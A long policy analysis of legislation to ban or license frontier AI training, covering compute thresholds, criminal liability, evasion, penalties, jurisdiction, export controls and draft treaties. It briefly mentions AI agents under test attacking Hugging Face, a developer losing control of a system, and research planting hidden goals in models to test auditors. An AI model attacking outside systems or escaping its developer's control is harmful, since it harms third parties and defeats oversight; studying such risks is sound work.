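Some developers would exceed the compute limit by accident. The two standard ways of counting computation differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a company that expects to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could find that it used 1.1 × 10^25 by the other. A legislature has to decide whether exceeding the limit by accident is an offence.

Under strict liability, a developer could be convicted for exceeding the limit by accident, because the prosecutor would have to prove only that the training run exceeded it. Developers would keep well below the limit to be safe. Strict liability is normal for minor offences such as speeding, but courts resist it when the punishment is severe. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the government prosecuted a man for possessing an unregistered machine gun, an offence with a maximum of ten years in prison. The US Supreme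 Court held that the government had to prove he knew his rifle could fire automatically. The High Court of Australia took a similar view in *He Kaw Teh v The Queen* (1985), a case about a man who had heroin in his suitcase and denied knowing it was there.

A requirement of actual knowledge is too lenient, because a company could escape liability by not counting its compute. The US bill takes a middle position. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms apply to people who violate the law recklessly, which in American criminal law usually means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A company that carefully calculated 8 × 10^24 FLOP and checked the total during the run would probably be innocent, while a company whose managers ignored their engineers' warning that the total might pass 10^25 would probably be guilty.

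Recklessness is much harder to apply to the ban on superintelligence. A prosecutor would have to show that managers saw a substantial risk that their next model would exceed people in most domains. Experts disagree widely about that risk, and a manager could honestly side with the sceptics. The best evidence would be the company's own forecasts and public warnings. The sponsors quote industry leaders who admit they do not fully understand their technology, and a court could treat such an admission as proof of awareness of the risk. That would give executives a reason to stop issuing these warnings, which would harm safety.

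A legislature can remove most of the uncertainty, at least about the compute limit, with a safe harbour, a rule that protects anyone who follows a set procedure. A developer would file its calculation before training, using an official formula, and record the actual total during the run. If it stopped before exceeding the limit under that formula, nobody could prosecute it over a different estimate. The developer would have to give up a little computing power in exchange for this certainty.

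US courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to understand. A threshold of 10^25 operations should pass that test if the law states how to count them. The phrase "most domains" is much more open to dispute.

### Attempts and evasion

In their materials, the sponsors promise penalties for attempted as well as completed violations. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so Congress would have to include attempts in the statute. To convict someone of an attempt, prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it.

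Most early steps in AI development look innocent, because companies also buy chips, collect text and hire engineers for lawful models. A written plan for a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, combined with the start of training, would probably be enough to prove an attempt. Without the plan, a prosecutor would have little evidence on day 20 of the run. Because an attempt requires intent, a reckless developer who had not yet exceeded the legal limit would generally not have committed one.

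A duty to file a plan avoids much of this difficulty. If the law forbids anyone to start a large run without registering it, the offence is complete on the first day, and a court does not need to guess how large the run would have become. The registration threshold could be well below the limit, perhaps at 10^24 FLOP. The US bill would introduce development plans only after the pause, although they would be just as useful during it.

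A ban needs a separate provision against evasion, because a developer might divide a training run among several companies, each of which stays below 10^25 operations and hands its weights to the next. Under American law, banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and a customer who splits a deposit into smaller amounts to avoid the report commits a crime, even if the money was lawfully obtained. A ban could likewise make it an offence to divide training to avoid the limit. The offence would have to require proof of that purpose, because developers routinely build on each other's models for ordinary reasons.

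### Who is liable, and for what

Hundreds of people may contribute to a large model, and most of them know little about its total computation. Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals acting outside a company. The Standard adds that other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. It makes sense to concentrate prison terms on those who can stop a training run. This also leaves junior staff freer to report a violation, since they are less likely to incriminate themselves.

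The sponsors describe the 20-year maximum as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. One of those penalties is higher: federal law sets a minimum of 25 years for knowingly taking part in making an atomic weapon without authority. Still, the comparison shows that the sponsors see creating the system as the crime, whether or not anyone uses it.

The sponsors threaten companies with a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve permanently. Tom's Guide mentions two narrower sanctions: loss of authorisation to operate, and forfeiture of assets and intellectual property connected with a violation.

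Forfeiture may be the most important of these for safety, because it takes the weights away from the company. A fine leaves the model with the company that broke the law. Dissolution alone could be worse, since liquidators normally sell a failed company's assets to the highest bidder. The statute would have to require the company to surrender every copy and specify whether the government should destroy them all or keep one for study. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but the same question arises for an ordinary model slightly above 10^25 FLOP.

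Very harsh penalties can also make prosecutors hesitate. A US jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002. The firm, which employed about 28,000 people in the United States, gave up its auditing business within months, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005. An AI company that supplies hospitals and government departments would be at least as difficult to close, so a regulator whose only penalty was closure might never use it against a minor breach.

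Fines are easier to impose, but a rich company may regard them as a cost of doing business. S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill on testing, would impose a fine of at least $1 million a day. That is $365 million a year, or less than 2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company. If breaking the law gave that company a model worth several billion dollars, neither fine would deter it much. Prison for the people in charge is different because the company cannot serve the sentence for them. The most workable scheme would probably start with an order to stop and a fine based on turnover, and keep prison for people who hid a training run or ignored the order.

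### Existing models and their updates

The US Constitution forbids criminal punishment for acts that were lawful when committed, so a new US ban could not punish OpenAI for training GPT-4 before the ban. It could regulate what companies do with such models after it takes effect.

Tom's Guide says that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. According to The Standard, a company could keep selling a model already on the market during the pause but could not modify or fine-tune it. Epoch AI had counted 33 models of at least 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and the pause would bar changes to all of them in the United States. They would gradually become outdated, and rivals could not surpass them with anything trained at the same scale. A competitor whose model was finished but unreleased when the law took effect could not release it, however similar it was to those on sale.

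A ban on modification also blocks repairs, because retraining a model to refuse a newly discovered kind of harmful request changes its weights. Other repairs use a separate classifier, like the one Anthropic trained after the US government withdrew Claude Fable 5. Small classifiers need far less than 10^25 FLOP, but a strict court might regard the model and its classifier as one system. A pause should exempt safety repairs from the start, with prompt notice to the authorities, because the department that could approve them might not yet exist.

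The effect on small users is even greater. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on a million tokens of a company's own documents takes about a four-millionth of 10^25 FLOP, but it would violate the pause because the model was already above the threshold. Many users instead train a small add-on file and leave the original weights unchanged. A court would have to decide whether that counts as modifying the model.

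If the 20-year maximum applied to this part of the pause, someone who adjusted an open-weight model at home would face the same maximum sentence as the head of a company that trained a new one. Limiting the offence to changes that use more than a set amount of computation would exclude most such cases. It would also exempt the occasional small change that makes a model much more capable, but a law that made every small change a serious offence would be impossible to enforce evenly.

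The New South Wales proposal would have banned the development of models more powerful than GPT-4 in the state, but left people free to import and use them. It had no rule on modifying them, although local companies were much more likely to do that than to train a rival to GPT-4.

### Safety research

A limit on training compute does not restrict most small-scale safety research. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtering training data, for example, used models with 6.9 billion parameters. Such a model would need about 240 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^25 FLOP, far more than anyone would use. Researchers could also keep querying large models already on the market, because running a model does not change it.

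Under a ban, researchers could no longer run experiments that alter the largest models. Some of these experiments fine-tune a model to test whether its safeguards can be removed. Others give a model a hidden goal and check whether auditors can find it. Results from small models don't always hold for larger ones, so a ban would make the systems that cause most concern harder to study.

An exemption for anything that a developer describes as safety research would defeat the ban, because a company could present almost any improvement as a safety measure. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and much more useful. Exempting approved projects would be better. Researchers in the United States who work with heroin or LSD must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration, and a similar permit for AI could specify the model, limit the added computation, require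 secure premises and forbid release. Universities would have to wait for approval but would avoid having to argue about motives in a criminal trial.

The ban on precursor characteristics needs an exemption even more than the compute limit does, because a laboratory can test a system for these characteristics only once it has the system. If possessing a system with them were itself a crime, the laboratory would have a reason not to test. Requiring laboratories to report the characteristics promptly and secure the weights, and exempting those that do so from penalties, would give them a reason to test.

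### Licensing and testing instead

A government could license the development of powerful models instead of banning it. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to get a licence from an independent body. To keep its licence, a company would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control the quality of its data and report incidents. The body could audit applicants, and people harmed by a system could sue.

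The same two senators introduced a weaker bill, S. 2938, two years later. It would require only federal testing and would not restrict training. A clause reproduced on Congress.wiki would prohibit anyone who has not complied from deploying a covered model commercially. The Department of Energy would have to set up the testing programme within 90 days of enactment.

| Instrument | Before training | Before release | Main sanction |
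|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales proposal | Nothing above GPT-4's level allowed | No separate step | Turnover-based fines and criminal penalties |
| 2026 bill, after the pause | Charter and development plan | Final approval | Prison, loss of charter, forfeiture |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Licence for the company | Tests as a licence condition | Action by the licensing body, private lawsuits |
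| S. 2938 | No requirement | Participation in federal tests | At least $1 million a day |

Licensing addresses one of the main objections to a ban, because a developer with good safeguards can go ahead. It also creates a clear offence, training without a licence, which is easier to prove than the danger of a model. Its success depends on the licensing body, which would in effect impose a ban if it refused every application, and might refuse none if its officials relied on the companies for their expertise.

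Small companies would also find it harder than large ones to afford an application. Sam Altman recommended a licensing agency to Blumenthal's subcommittee in May 2023, and critics suspected that OpenAI wanted protection from competitors. Aircraft manufacturers and drug companies also work under approvals that favour experienced applicants, so the suspicion does not make licensing wrong, but it is a reason to publish the conditions in advance and apply them equally.

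Testing before release is the least intrusive of these options, and a government could introduce it fastest. But it comes too late to prevent an accident during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was still testing. S. 2938 also sets no pass mark, and requiring models to pass would make testing much more like licensing.

The federal government has so far taken an even milder approach. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. An executive order cannot prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, but it shows that the president would probably veto one.

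### American states and federal law

Congress has broad power over interstate commerce and could almost certainly regulate the training of commercial AI models. A state ban could be pre-empted, meaning overridden by a valid federal law. Congress can pre-empt state law expressly, or a court can infer pre-emption because the two laws conflict or because the federal rules leave no room for state ones.

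No federal statute generally prevents states from regulating how companies develop AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order does not itself override those laws, because a president cannot do that without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

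The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would leave states in control of AI deployment but not development, according to the American Action Forum's account of the 2 June text. On that reading, it would pre-empt a state ban on training. But the text is a discussion draft without a bill number, so it currently has no pre-emptive effect.

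A federal licensing law could threaten a state ban even if it did not mention state bans. The closest precedent is *Pacific Gas & Electric* (1983), which concerned nuclear power. California had stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government found a way to dispose of their waste, and a utility argued that federal law already governed the industry. The Supreme Court upheld the moratorium because California was protecting its residents from economic costs. The court also said that Congress had reserved nuclear safety to the federal government, so a moratorium based on safety would have been invalid.

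An AI ban is openly about safety, so a federal law modelled on nuclear regulation might well displace it. Until Congress passes such a law, the state's position is fairly strong. The Constitution also limits state laws that burden interstate commerce, but a ban that treats local and outside companies alike does not discriminate. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were outside California. A ban on training inside the state would burden the rest of the country much less.

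### Free speech

The First Amendment applies to both federal and state laws. Opponents of a ban can argue that a model consists of information that people create from text and use to produce more text, and that the government needs a very good reason to forbid this. Older cases about software give them some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

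Model weights fit less naturally into the category of protected speech. No one can read a file of 405 billion numbers and learn what its author thinks, and people value the file mainly for what it does when a computer runs it. Courts have allowed more regulation of what software does than of what it expresses. They have also not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that they are.

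A compute threshold has a legal advantage because it applies regardless of subject or opinion. Even if training counted as expression, a court would probably use the intermediate standard from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). The government would have to show that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and is no greater than that interest requires. The Supreme Court applied a similar standard in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States, and it gave considerable weight to the government's security concerns.

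The government would find the second half of the test harder to meet. Opponents would argue that licensing and testing could achieve the same goal with less restriction, and would show the court harmless models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Under this standard, the government does not have to choose the least restrictive method, but it cannot restrict far more than it needs to. A temporary pause on the largest training runs would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent limit at GPT-4's level that officials lowered every year.

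Rules on publication are more vulnerable to a free speech challenge than rules on training. If researchers needed official approval before posting weights or describing a more efficient method, a court might treat the requirement as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens, which American judges rarely permit. A ban based on a model's ability to deceive or persuade would also get closer scrutiny from courts, because it comes nearer to regulating what the model can say.

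### New South Wales and the Commonwealth

The parliament of New South Wales can make laws for the state on almost any subject, so it would need no special legislative power to ban the training of AI models. It has banned the creation of dangerous technology before, in a 1986 statute that prohibits building nuclear reactors to generate electricity in the state.

The main limit on an Australian state's power to ban AI development is section 109 of the Constitution, under which federal law prevails over inconsistent state law. Australia has no general statute on AI development, and in December 2025 the federal government chose to rely mainly on existing laws, so a state ban would conflict with little federal law. That could change quickly, and a federal law that licensed the training of powerful models would probably override a state law that made the same training a crime.

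The two governments could also agree to divide responsibility for regulating AI, as they did with genetically modified crops. The federal regulator decides whether a crop is safe for people and the environment, while states may restrict it to protect their markets. New South Wales kept a moratorium on growing some of these crops from 2003 to 2021. As in the California nuclear case, it mattered that the state's reason was economic, so a state that banned AI because it was dangerous could not rely on that arrangement without a new agreement.

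Australia's constitution protects free speech much more narrowly than that of the United States. It protects only political communication, and a law may restrict even that if it serves a legitimate purpose and is proportionate to it. A court would be unlikely to strike down a limit on computation on free speech grounds.

The Campaign for AI Safety thought a federal ban would be more effective than a state one, but it is legally more complicated. The federal parliament can legislate only on the subjects listed in the Constitution, and artificial intelligence is not one of them. Its power over corporations would cover every company likely to train a large model, but not an individual working alone. Parliament could use its powers over telecommunications and external affairs to fill part of the gap, or the states could refer the subject to it.

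### EU member states

A member state of the European Union has much less room to act. The AI Act sets common rules so that companies can operate across the single market. According to its first recital, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. If France banned training above 10^25 FLOP, a developer such as Mistral could ask a court to set the law aside.

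The recital mentions development by name, so France would find it difficult to argue that the Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market and therefore leaves it to national parliaments. Once the EU has harmonised a field, its treaties let a country add stricter rules only on the basis of new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and a problem specific to that country. The European Commission must also approve the rules. A worldwide risk from advanced AI hardly fits those conditions.

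Member states have more freedom to legislate on national security grounds, because the treaties leave national security to each state and the AI Act excludes systems used only for that purpose. But the EU's Court of Justice has held that a government cannot avoid EU law merely by citing national security. To justify a general ban on commercial training, a government would have to show a much closer connection to a specific threat than it would to justify an order to one company whose model could attack the power grid.

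The EU could adopt a ban itself if the European Parliament and the member governments passed legislation amending the Act. The ban would then apply in all 27 countries. The Commission could not impose one through its existing power to change the 10^25 threshold, because the threshold only determines which models carry extra duties.

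## What one jurisdiction's ban does to development elsewhere

The main objection to a ban in one jurisdiction is that developers can move. Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to cap the computation that goes into AI, writes in Keep the Future Human that a local prohibition on developing a technology "can generally be circumvented by changing location." He therefore thinks that bans on development mostly need international agreement. The objection is weaker where developers would have to leave more behind, and they would leave very little in New South Wales but a great deal in the United States.

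### Ways around a local ban

A developer facing a ban can move its training run, its company or both to another jurisdiction. The run is easier to move. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days needs about 3,200 H100s, or roughly one in 5,000 of that total, so many countries could host it. A company's researchers have homes and may need visas, but if the ban covered only New South Wales, a start-up in Sydney could open an office in Melbourne within weeks.

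A local company can also keep its staff where they are and rent chips abroad, which is lawful if the ban covers only training on local chips.

Residents who only want to use a model stronger than GPT-4 don't need to train one. They can pay for a foreign company's service or download a foreign model's weights, as the New South Wales proposal would have allowed. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the largest open-weight model by far is Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights.

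A legislature could add other rules to close these gaps.

| Way around the ban | Rule that would close it | Main weakness of that rule |
|---|---|---|
| Move the company or the run | Make the offence apply to residents and local firms abroad | Founders can emigrate |
| Rent chips abroad | Limit foreign training by domestic firms | The evidence is in another country |
| Use a foreign service | Forbid companies to supply it locally | Users can disguise their location |
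| Download foreign weights | Forbid importing or possessing them | Files are easy to copy and hide |

Supply restrictions work fairly well against hosted services, because a foreign company will usually obey regulators in a country where it wants to do business. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Some users got around the block with virtual private networks, which made them appear to be in another country.

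A government can also regulate what its own people do abroad. In October 2022, the United States barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence, and many American engineers stopped working there. In 2025, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would forbid Americans to do AI research in China and ban imports of Chinese AI technology. A similar rule in New South Wales could stop a Sydney company from training a model in Oregon, but prosecutors would need the cloud provider's records and could not reach a founder who emigrated.

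Downloaded weights are the hardest to control. A ban on importing them would have little effect unless it also covered possession, and it would then apply to thousands of ordinary users instead of a few large developers.

### A state with no frontier developer

The Campaign for AI Safety expected its ban to have a minimal effect in New South Wales, and it would have even less effect elsewhere. No leading developer trains its models in the state, so the ban would not delay any of them. A local company with a promising method might move to another state and develop its model there, and New South Wales would lose some jobs and tax revenue.

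New South Wales may have more AI development to prohibit in future. In December 2025, OpenAI and the Australian company NextDC announced plans for a A$7 billion AI data centre in western Sydney. *Who is importing mountains of AI chips?* (Murphy, 2026) described a surge of chip imports into Australia early in 2026, probably for cloud companies and data-centre operators. But even if the state hosted a large training site, a developer could use one in Victoria instead.

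A ban in New South Wales could still be useful if larger jurisdictions later adopted one. Developers would then look for somewhere else to work, and a stable, wealthy state with new data centres would be an obvious choice. By legislating early, the state would at least commit itself to not taking them in. But this benefit depends entirely on what other governments do, and the state could wait to legislate until they had acted.

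The Australian submission by simplythought points out that a catastrophe caused by AI would affect Australians wherever someone built the system. It concludes that Australia should write rules simple enough for other countries to copy, press them to do so, and fund safety research that it can share. This seems a better use of a small country's influence than a criminal law that would apply to nobody, although Australian diplomats might find it easier to ask other countries for limits that Australia had already accepted.

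### A host of large data centres

A jurisdiction with many data centres can do more, because a developer that has to leave loses the use of expensive equipment. Suppose it has a share s of the world's AI computing, and computing everywhere else grows by a factor of g each year. If the ban put all of the jurisdiction's chips out of use, the rest of the world would return to the previous total after

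t = ln(1 / (1 − s)) / ln(g)

years. Stanford HAI reports that global AI computing has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world would replace a 5% share in about 16 days and a 10% share in about a month.

Even those figures are probably too high, because a ban on training leaves inference lawful, and developers need enormous amounts of computing to answer their customers' questions. A company with sites in several countries could run its chatbot in the jurisdiction with the ban and move its training elsewhere, losing little more than the time it took to reorganise.

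The delay could be much longer for a company that depends on one site. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* names SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the largest AI data centre in the world. If Tennessee banned large training runs, SpaceX could not quickly replace a site of that size. But it also has a site a few kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi, and it could rent chips from other companies. A state ban might therefore set SpaceX back by several months and hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic, in which case it would mostly change which company was ahead.

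Host jurisdictions could achieve much more by acting together. Aguirre assigns his proposed caps to the "jurisdictions hosting AI systems", which are fairly few. The group would have to include the countries now building large sites. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the largest projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe at almost 24 gigawatts, more than it forecasts for Europe by 2031, although some may never be built.

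### The United States

A ban by the United States would apply to a large share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing acquired worldwide since 2022 has ended up there, compared with about 10% in China. The writer Dror Poleg attributes nearly all frontier training compute to those two countries, in a calculation from Epoch AI's database of notable models, updated in August 2026.

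With s at 72%, the formula gives a delay of about 13 months, the time the remaining 28% of the world's computing would take to grow to the old total. This assumes computing elsewhere keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, which it could do only if American companies kept selling chips abroad. If growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, the delay would be just over three years.

The effect of an American ban on development elsewhere would depend heavily on whether it covered American firms' work overseas. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, and some of it is in other countries. If the ban applied only on American soil, these companies could build their next large training sites in the Gulf or South-East Asia, and the time needed for construction would add to the delay. If it also covered their work abroad, it would prevent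 most of this relocation, because few foreign companies could afford to take their place.

Another way to estimate the delay is to look at the lag between American and Chinese models. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put the lag at about eight months.

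The size of the gap is in dispute. In July, Moonshot published 35 test results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them. But developers choose which results to publish, and government testers found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

If all American developers stopped and Chinese ones carried on, the delay in months would be

D = (L + T) / r − T

Here L is the present lag, T is how long American developers would have taken to reach a given new level, and r is the speed of Chinese progress after the ban divided by the speed of American progress before it. If the lag is seven months and the new level was a year away, D is seven months if Chinese developers match the old American pace, 26 months if they move at half that pace, and about four months if they move 20% faster.

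Nobody knows r. Chinese developers benefit from American work, including published research, and DW (2026) also reports accusations of intellectual property theft. If Chinese progress relies heavily on learning from American models, it would slow once there were no new ones to learn from. But American researchers who could no longer work at home might take jobs abroad, and Beijing might spend more if it saw a chance to lead.

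### The argument that a ban would help China

When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, said it would give China a strategic advantage. In ITIF's *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation* (2026), he argues that China would keep developing AI even if the United States stopped, so the ban would weaken the American economy and national security "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks."

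The first half of this argument is strong for a long ban. If American models stopped improving today and Chinese models kept improving at the recent pace, China would catch up in about seven months. On Epoch AI's index, where the best score has risen by 14 points a year, China would be about 34 points ahead after three years. At half that pace, it would catch up after 14 months and be about 13 points ahead after three years. American developers could keep improving models below 10^25 FLOP, which would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

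The claim that a ban would not reduce the risks is weaker. If the main danger is that a developer loses control of a system in its own data centre, fewer companies building such systems means fewer chances of an accident. Suppose that American developers as a group have a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster, and Chinese developers independently have the same. Stopping the Americans would reduce the total risk from nearly 4% to 2%. The benefit would disappear if the Chinese risk doubled as a result, for example because Chinese companies hurried to exploit their lead. It would be larger if Chinese companies had been hurrying only to keep up with the Americans and slowed down after the ban.

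Advocates of a ban also reply that delay is valuable because it gives people time to build defences. But when the delay ended, Americans might face foreign systems that they could neither match nor inspect. The case for delay is most convincing if the American government has a plan for using the time. The 2026 bill includes such a plan, under which a new department would write rules during the pause.

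### A conditional ban

The United States could also make its ban depend on what China does. Some industry leaders have said they would accept this. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, quotes two of them in its findings. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

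Congress could delay the start of a ban until China adopted a comparable law. The United States would then give up nothing by passing it, but the ban wouldn't slow development until China acted, and China might be waiting for the United States. Alternatively, the ban could begin at once and lapse if a foreign developer trained a model above the limit. This would slow development sooner, but American intelligence agencies would have to detect the foreign training run, which is difficult for a run of only 10^25 FLOP.

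The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried something like a conditional ban in November 1958, when they stopped testing nuclear weapons without a treaty. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. The United States followed two weeks later. In 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test. Critics of conditional bans can point out that the Soviet Union had evidently prepared its 1961 tests while test-ban talks continued.

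An AI developer might be able to restart quickly too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that this is 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10^27 operations, about 50 times GPT-4's estimated training total, in 25 days. Recovering expertise would be harder than getting chips, though, because a company that had spent two years without large experiments would have lost staff and fallen behind on methods.

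### Legislating before a treaty

A domestic ban can also be a first step towards an international one. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says that the bill would make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordination with allies, and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The bill could not oblige other countries to agree, however.

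President Nixon's decision on biological weapons is an encouraging precedent in some ways. He renounced them for the United States in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, which helped produce a treaty banning them that opened for signature in 1972. But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built a far larger biological weapons programme, which Russia's president admitted in 1992. The United States lost little because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. It is less clear what would protect it if China secretly broke an AI treaty.

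### Chip exports

A US ban on training would also reduce American developers' demand for chips, and Nvidia would look for other customers. Unless Congress also restricted chip exports, more computing power could go to countries without a ban.

S. 4214 would address this problem by prohibiting exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those it demands of the United States. Even allies such as Britain and Australia would have to pass rules on AI safety, workers' share of the profits and the environment before they could buy American chips for these purposes. Some governments might do so because they have few other suppliers. Others would resent the pressure and invest in making their own chips.

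Export controls constrain China considerably for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI chip fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

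The American government could easily weaken these controls. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warns that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. In May 2026, the Office of Sen. Banks published the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill that would require the Commerce Department to certify that advanced chips would not support a foreign adversary's military or intelligence services. The bill is designed to keep the United States ahead of China and would do little to slow AI worldwide, since it would also speed up sales to allies.

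Smuggling also weakens the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Some of this hardware may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, draws attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China.

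Smuggling on this scale threatens a ban at GPT-4's level much more than it threatens American leadership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to significantly close the gap with the largest American cloud companies. But 660,000 H100-equivalents could repeat GPT-4's training in less than a day. Even Horinger, which runs on Huawei's own chips, could do it in about a week, though it would need nearly a year for a 10^27 FLOP run. Chip controls can therefore slow a foreign frontier developer but can no longer keep China below GPT-4.

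Aguirre suggests a more precise control, in which chips would report their location and stop working after a certain amount of training unless someone renewed their permission. The company that sells the chips would hold that power by default, so a government that regulated Nvidia could limit training in any country that bought its products. Aguirre notes that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and that Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the vast majority of the chips. The Netherlands has few frontier developers, but it could probably restrict development abroad far more than New South Wales could. Foreign buyers would have a strong reason to switch to any supplier that left out these controls.

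### Draft treaties and the countries outside them

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty would require members to prohibit AI systems above a "moratorium threshold", which it suggests should start at 10^24 FLOP, and to regulate those above a "danger threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Members would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year, report their large concentrations of chips, and negotiate to create an international agency. The agency could lift the moratorium if it found compelling evidence that human-level AI could be built safely.

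The treaty prohibits developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using these systems, for civilian or military purposes. A member therefore could not import and use a foreign model above the limit, as it could under a ban on development alone. The treaty would also make most of today's leading models illegal.

The draft treaty contains few provisions for countries that don't join. It would take effect 60 days after two countries ratified it, even if neither had a frontier developer. Members would report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a response. A member could leave with six months' notice. The treaty could therefore restrain countries that already wanted limits, but other countries would have no strong reason to sign.

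MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China rather than a single jurisdiction. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Members would keep all but very small groups of AI chips in places that inspectors could monitor, and restrict research into more efficient training.

MIRI takes non-members much more seriously. Its proposed coalition would keep AI chips and the equipment for making them away from countries outside it. If one of those countries still seemed likely to build superintelligence, members could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, force. A government that thought extinction less likely than MIRI does would see the risk of war over a data centre as a serious objection to signing.

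Members of the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreed to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that had not joined. Staying outside therefore meant losing access to a large market, and every country eventually joined. Restricting access to the best chips could put similar pressure on countries to join an AI ban, since a few suppliers make nearly all of them. But manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals, while a country that gave up advanced AI would have nothing equivalent to use instead.

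Neither AI draft can do much unless the two leading countries agree. Aguirre thinks China and the United States must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, because the record of preventing a major power from developing a technology it strongly wants "isn't great".

### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Supporters of a local ban also hope that other places will follow its example. In a well-known case from 1976, Harvard University planned a laboratory for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared the work might create a dangerous microbe. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments and later extended it. Work that needed only basic precautions continued.

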